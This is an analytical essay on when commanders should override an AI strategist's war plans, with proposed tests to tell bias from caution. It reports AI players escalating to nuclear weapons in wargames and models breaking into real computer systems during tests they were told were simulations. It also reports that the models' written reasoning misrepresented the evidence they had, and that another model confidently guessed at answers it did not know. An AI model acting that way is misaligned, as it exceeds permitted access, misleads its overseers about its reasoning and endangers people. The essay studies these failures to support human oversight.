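The commander's motive still matters because it changes what an observer can learn from the override. If the commander would have refused any plan from a machine, the refusal gives no information about this plan, and the observer should go back to the usual odds. If the machine's plans work 80 percent of the time and the staff's work 70 percent, the override lowers the expected chance of success by 10 points, which makes it a mistake only if those odds apply to this crossing.

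### Why the record may not carry over

The best argument for caution is that an AI strategist's good record in one wargame is weak evidence about its advice in a war with different aims, because an AI's behaviour can depend heavily on how people design the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players represent two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they looked for ways to avoid escalation. When the researchers told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear, as they report in War on the Rocks. In simulations by another researcher, Payne, AI players used tactical nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time.

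Wargames also need realistic opponents. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even an AI that could mirror human decisions in a wargame would not capture how strange people are. An AI strategist that had practised mainly against other AIs might be poorly prepared for human opponents.

Testing the AI on past crises would avoid some of these problems, but there have been few crises to test it on. If the AI's advice would have worked in 8 of 10 crises and the staff's in 6, someone who began by treating every success rate as equally likely should see only about an 82 percent chance that the AI is the better adviser. The AI may also have learned from its training data how those crises ended, in which case its record would overstate its ability to foresee how a new crisis will unfold.

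A real enemy also reacts to the machine. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, expect that if an AI becomes good at solving a given problem, a clever enemy will try to change the problem or corrupt the data the AI uses. The Stratego match suggests that adaptation alone may not be enough. The champion knew that the program's strategy was fixed and had 20 games to look for weaknesses, but he won only once. However, he could not change the rules, bring in an ally or tamper with what the program saw, all of which an enemy at war can try.

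### Plans that a commander cannot check

Sometimes a plan is too original for a commander to judge. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) gives the example of General Grant, who in 1863 left his supply lines behind to attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate Sherman thought the plan reckless, but it worked. Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to propose strategies that look just as wrong to experienced officers, because the more creative a strategy is, the harder it is to understand. A commander must then follow a plan without understanding it or risk losing to an enemy who trusts its own AI.

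How strange a plan looks is poor evidence of its quality, since good and bad plans can both look strange and some bad plans look normal. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame at the Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked an AI for a plan. The plan seemed valid but ignored resource limits, which the team took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one member said, "The machine said it was okay." The AI was an older model, so the episode is weak evidence of how often current systems make such mistakes. But it shows that a commander can check some things without following a plan's logic, such as whether the force has enough fuel, boats and time.

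Asking the AI to explain its plan helps less than it might seem to. Hill and Blair warn that an explanation can sound plausible and have little to do with how the system reached its answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave an example in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its models had broken into real computer systems during tests that the instructions described as simulations. Anthropic first accepted the models' written reasoning, which described the systems as simulated. On closer study, it found that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real, and it concluded that it should not have relied only on their written reasoning.

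A confident answer can also be wrong. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, guessed on 59 percent of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. Those questions covered general knowledge, so the figure does not predict how often an AI strategist would invent facts about an enemy. But it is a good reason to confirm the facts behind a plan from a second source.

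### Predicting outcomes and choosing aims

Some overrides don't depend on doubting the machine's ability. Goldfarb and Lindsay separate prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgement, which decides what outcomes are worth. An AI strategist might predict that crossing now will end the campaign a month sooner and lead to 200 more deaths. Deciding whether a month is worth 200 lives requires judgement, and a better record of predictions gives the machine no special authority on that question.

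Goldfarb and Lindsay combine this distinction with the amount of data available:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgement** | Humans and machines work together, as in planning | Humans have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

The bottom right corner of the table is now its least certain part. The essay dates from 2020, and since then programs that generate their own data through self-play have beaten the best humans at games with much hidden information. Machines may therefore have overtaken humans at the predictions that strategy needs. That would not settle who should choose the aims of a war, because the objection to letting a machine choose them does not depend on how well it predicts.

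A leader could use this objection to excuse any override. That excuse is weaker if the leader told the AI beforehand what losses were acceptable and the plan stays within them. A leader who still rejects the plan has either changed the aim, which a leader may do, or is rejecting it for a reason other than the one given. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that people can specify their judgements in advance in clear-cut situations, but doubt that they can in complex ones. League and Dawson's nuclear game shows the danger: one side received an aim and pursued it with weapons that most leaders would want to rule out.

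### Whether human advisers do better

Most doubts about the machine also apply to the staff. Officers build their records in exercises and past wars, enemies deceive them, and they cannot always explain their intuitions. A doubt supports an override only if it lowers the machine's expected success rate more than the staff's. Even then, the machine may still be the better adviser, as it would be if moving from exercises to war cut its success rate from 80 to 60 percent and the staff's from 70 to 55.

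People also seem to do worse on unfamiliar problems. The human planners in the Air Force experiment struggled partly because the scenarios were new to them. In another exercise that Wilcox and Metcalf describe, students used AI to develop American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor their AI raised the subject of Taiwan, and the experienced human leading the exercise noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that AI cannot reason its way to possibilities with no precedent, but the episode favours an outside expert over both the AI and its users.

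Michael Santoro, a professor of management who writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point, goes further and argues that last-minute human overrides are the least reliable way to correct a military AI. In his example, soldiers have a report linking a white van to a threat, but any white van they see might be harmless. If they tell the vans apart by systematic clues, engineers can build those clues into the machine; otherwise, the soldiers are relying on intuition under stress. A situation too new for the machine is probably too new for a tired operator. Santoro wants people to decide in advance how to weigh missed threats against harm to civilians, and then to watch for signs that the whole system is failing.

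The US Navy already forbids some overrides. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that F/A-18 pilots must keep their hands off the controls during catapult launches from a carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

Both arguments are strongest for fast decisions in which the human knows no more than the machine. A president usually has hours or days to consider a plan, and may have information the machine lacks. Carriers also launch aircraft repeatedly in nearly the same way, so the Navy can find out whether pilots' corrections help. Nobody can test a rule against overriding invasion plans in that way. A leader does better to decide in advance what would justify an override than to give up the power to override.

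### Tests that separate bias from caution

One simple test is to have leaders write down their reasons for an override before anyone knows the outcome. The note should name the fact that the AI lacked, the assumption that no longer holds or the aim that the plan would sacrifice. It should also estimate each plan's chance of success and state what would change the leader's mind. A reviewer can then ask whether the same reason counts against the alternative. If a commander rejects the machine's crossing because the images of the far bank are two days old, but accepts a staff plan that relies on the same images, their age was not the real reason.

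People can write convincing reasons for decisions they have already made on instinct, so the note does not prove good faith. The note is more informative if the leader sets limits, such as the maximum acceptable losses, before seeing any plan. This takes time, which may be scarce. Hill and Blair cite a simulated Taiwan crisis in which leaders slowed their decisions by questioning the AI's logic.

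A second test is to hide the source of some advice from leaders. A headquarters could put plans from the AI and the staff into one standard format, since an AI's style can reveal the source. It could then label the source on a random half of the plans and compare how often officers accept the AI's plans with and without the label. Boyce and colleagues suggest something similar for the War College exam, because their examiners knew they were grading an AI.

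Well-calibrated officers should accept the AI's plans somewhat more often when they are labelled, because the label identifies the adviser with the better record. If officers accept labelled plans less often, the most likely explanation is aversion, unless they know that the AI lacked important information. The test needs many decisions, so it is better at finding bias across a headquarters than in one commander. With 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled plans, a gap of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

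Scoring overrides over time shows whether they help, whether they come from bias or caution. Where possible, a headquarters should run both plans through the same simulation, since the real outcome of the rejected plan can't be observed. Yes-or-no questions are easier to score, but a few successes prove little. If a commander overrides the machine on 20 such questions and is right on 13, someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 13 percent of the time.

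Overrides also look like aversion if they cluster after visible failures, whatever the new plan is like, but like caution if they cluster where the military intelligence is old or independent AIs disagree. Hill and Blair propose using such disagreements to decide when humans should step in, and treating agreement as a reason for trust. That works only if the AIs make different mistakes. If two AIs are each right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they are right 94 percent of the time when they agree. If they always make the same errors, they are right only 80 percent of the time when they agree, and systems that learned from the same writings on war may be closer to this second case.

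A leader who decides only once whether to start a war leaves no pattern of overrides to examine. The staff can still hide where each plan came from until the leader has compared the plans, and keep the leader's written reasons for a later inquiry.
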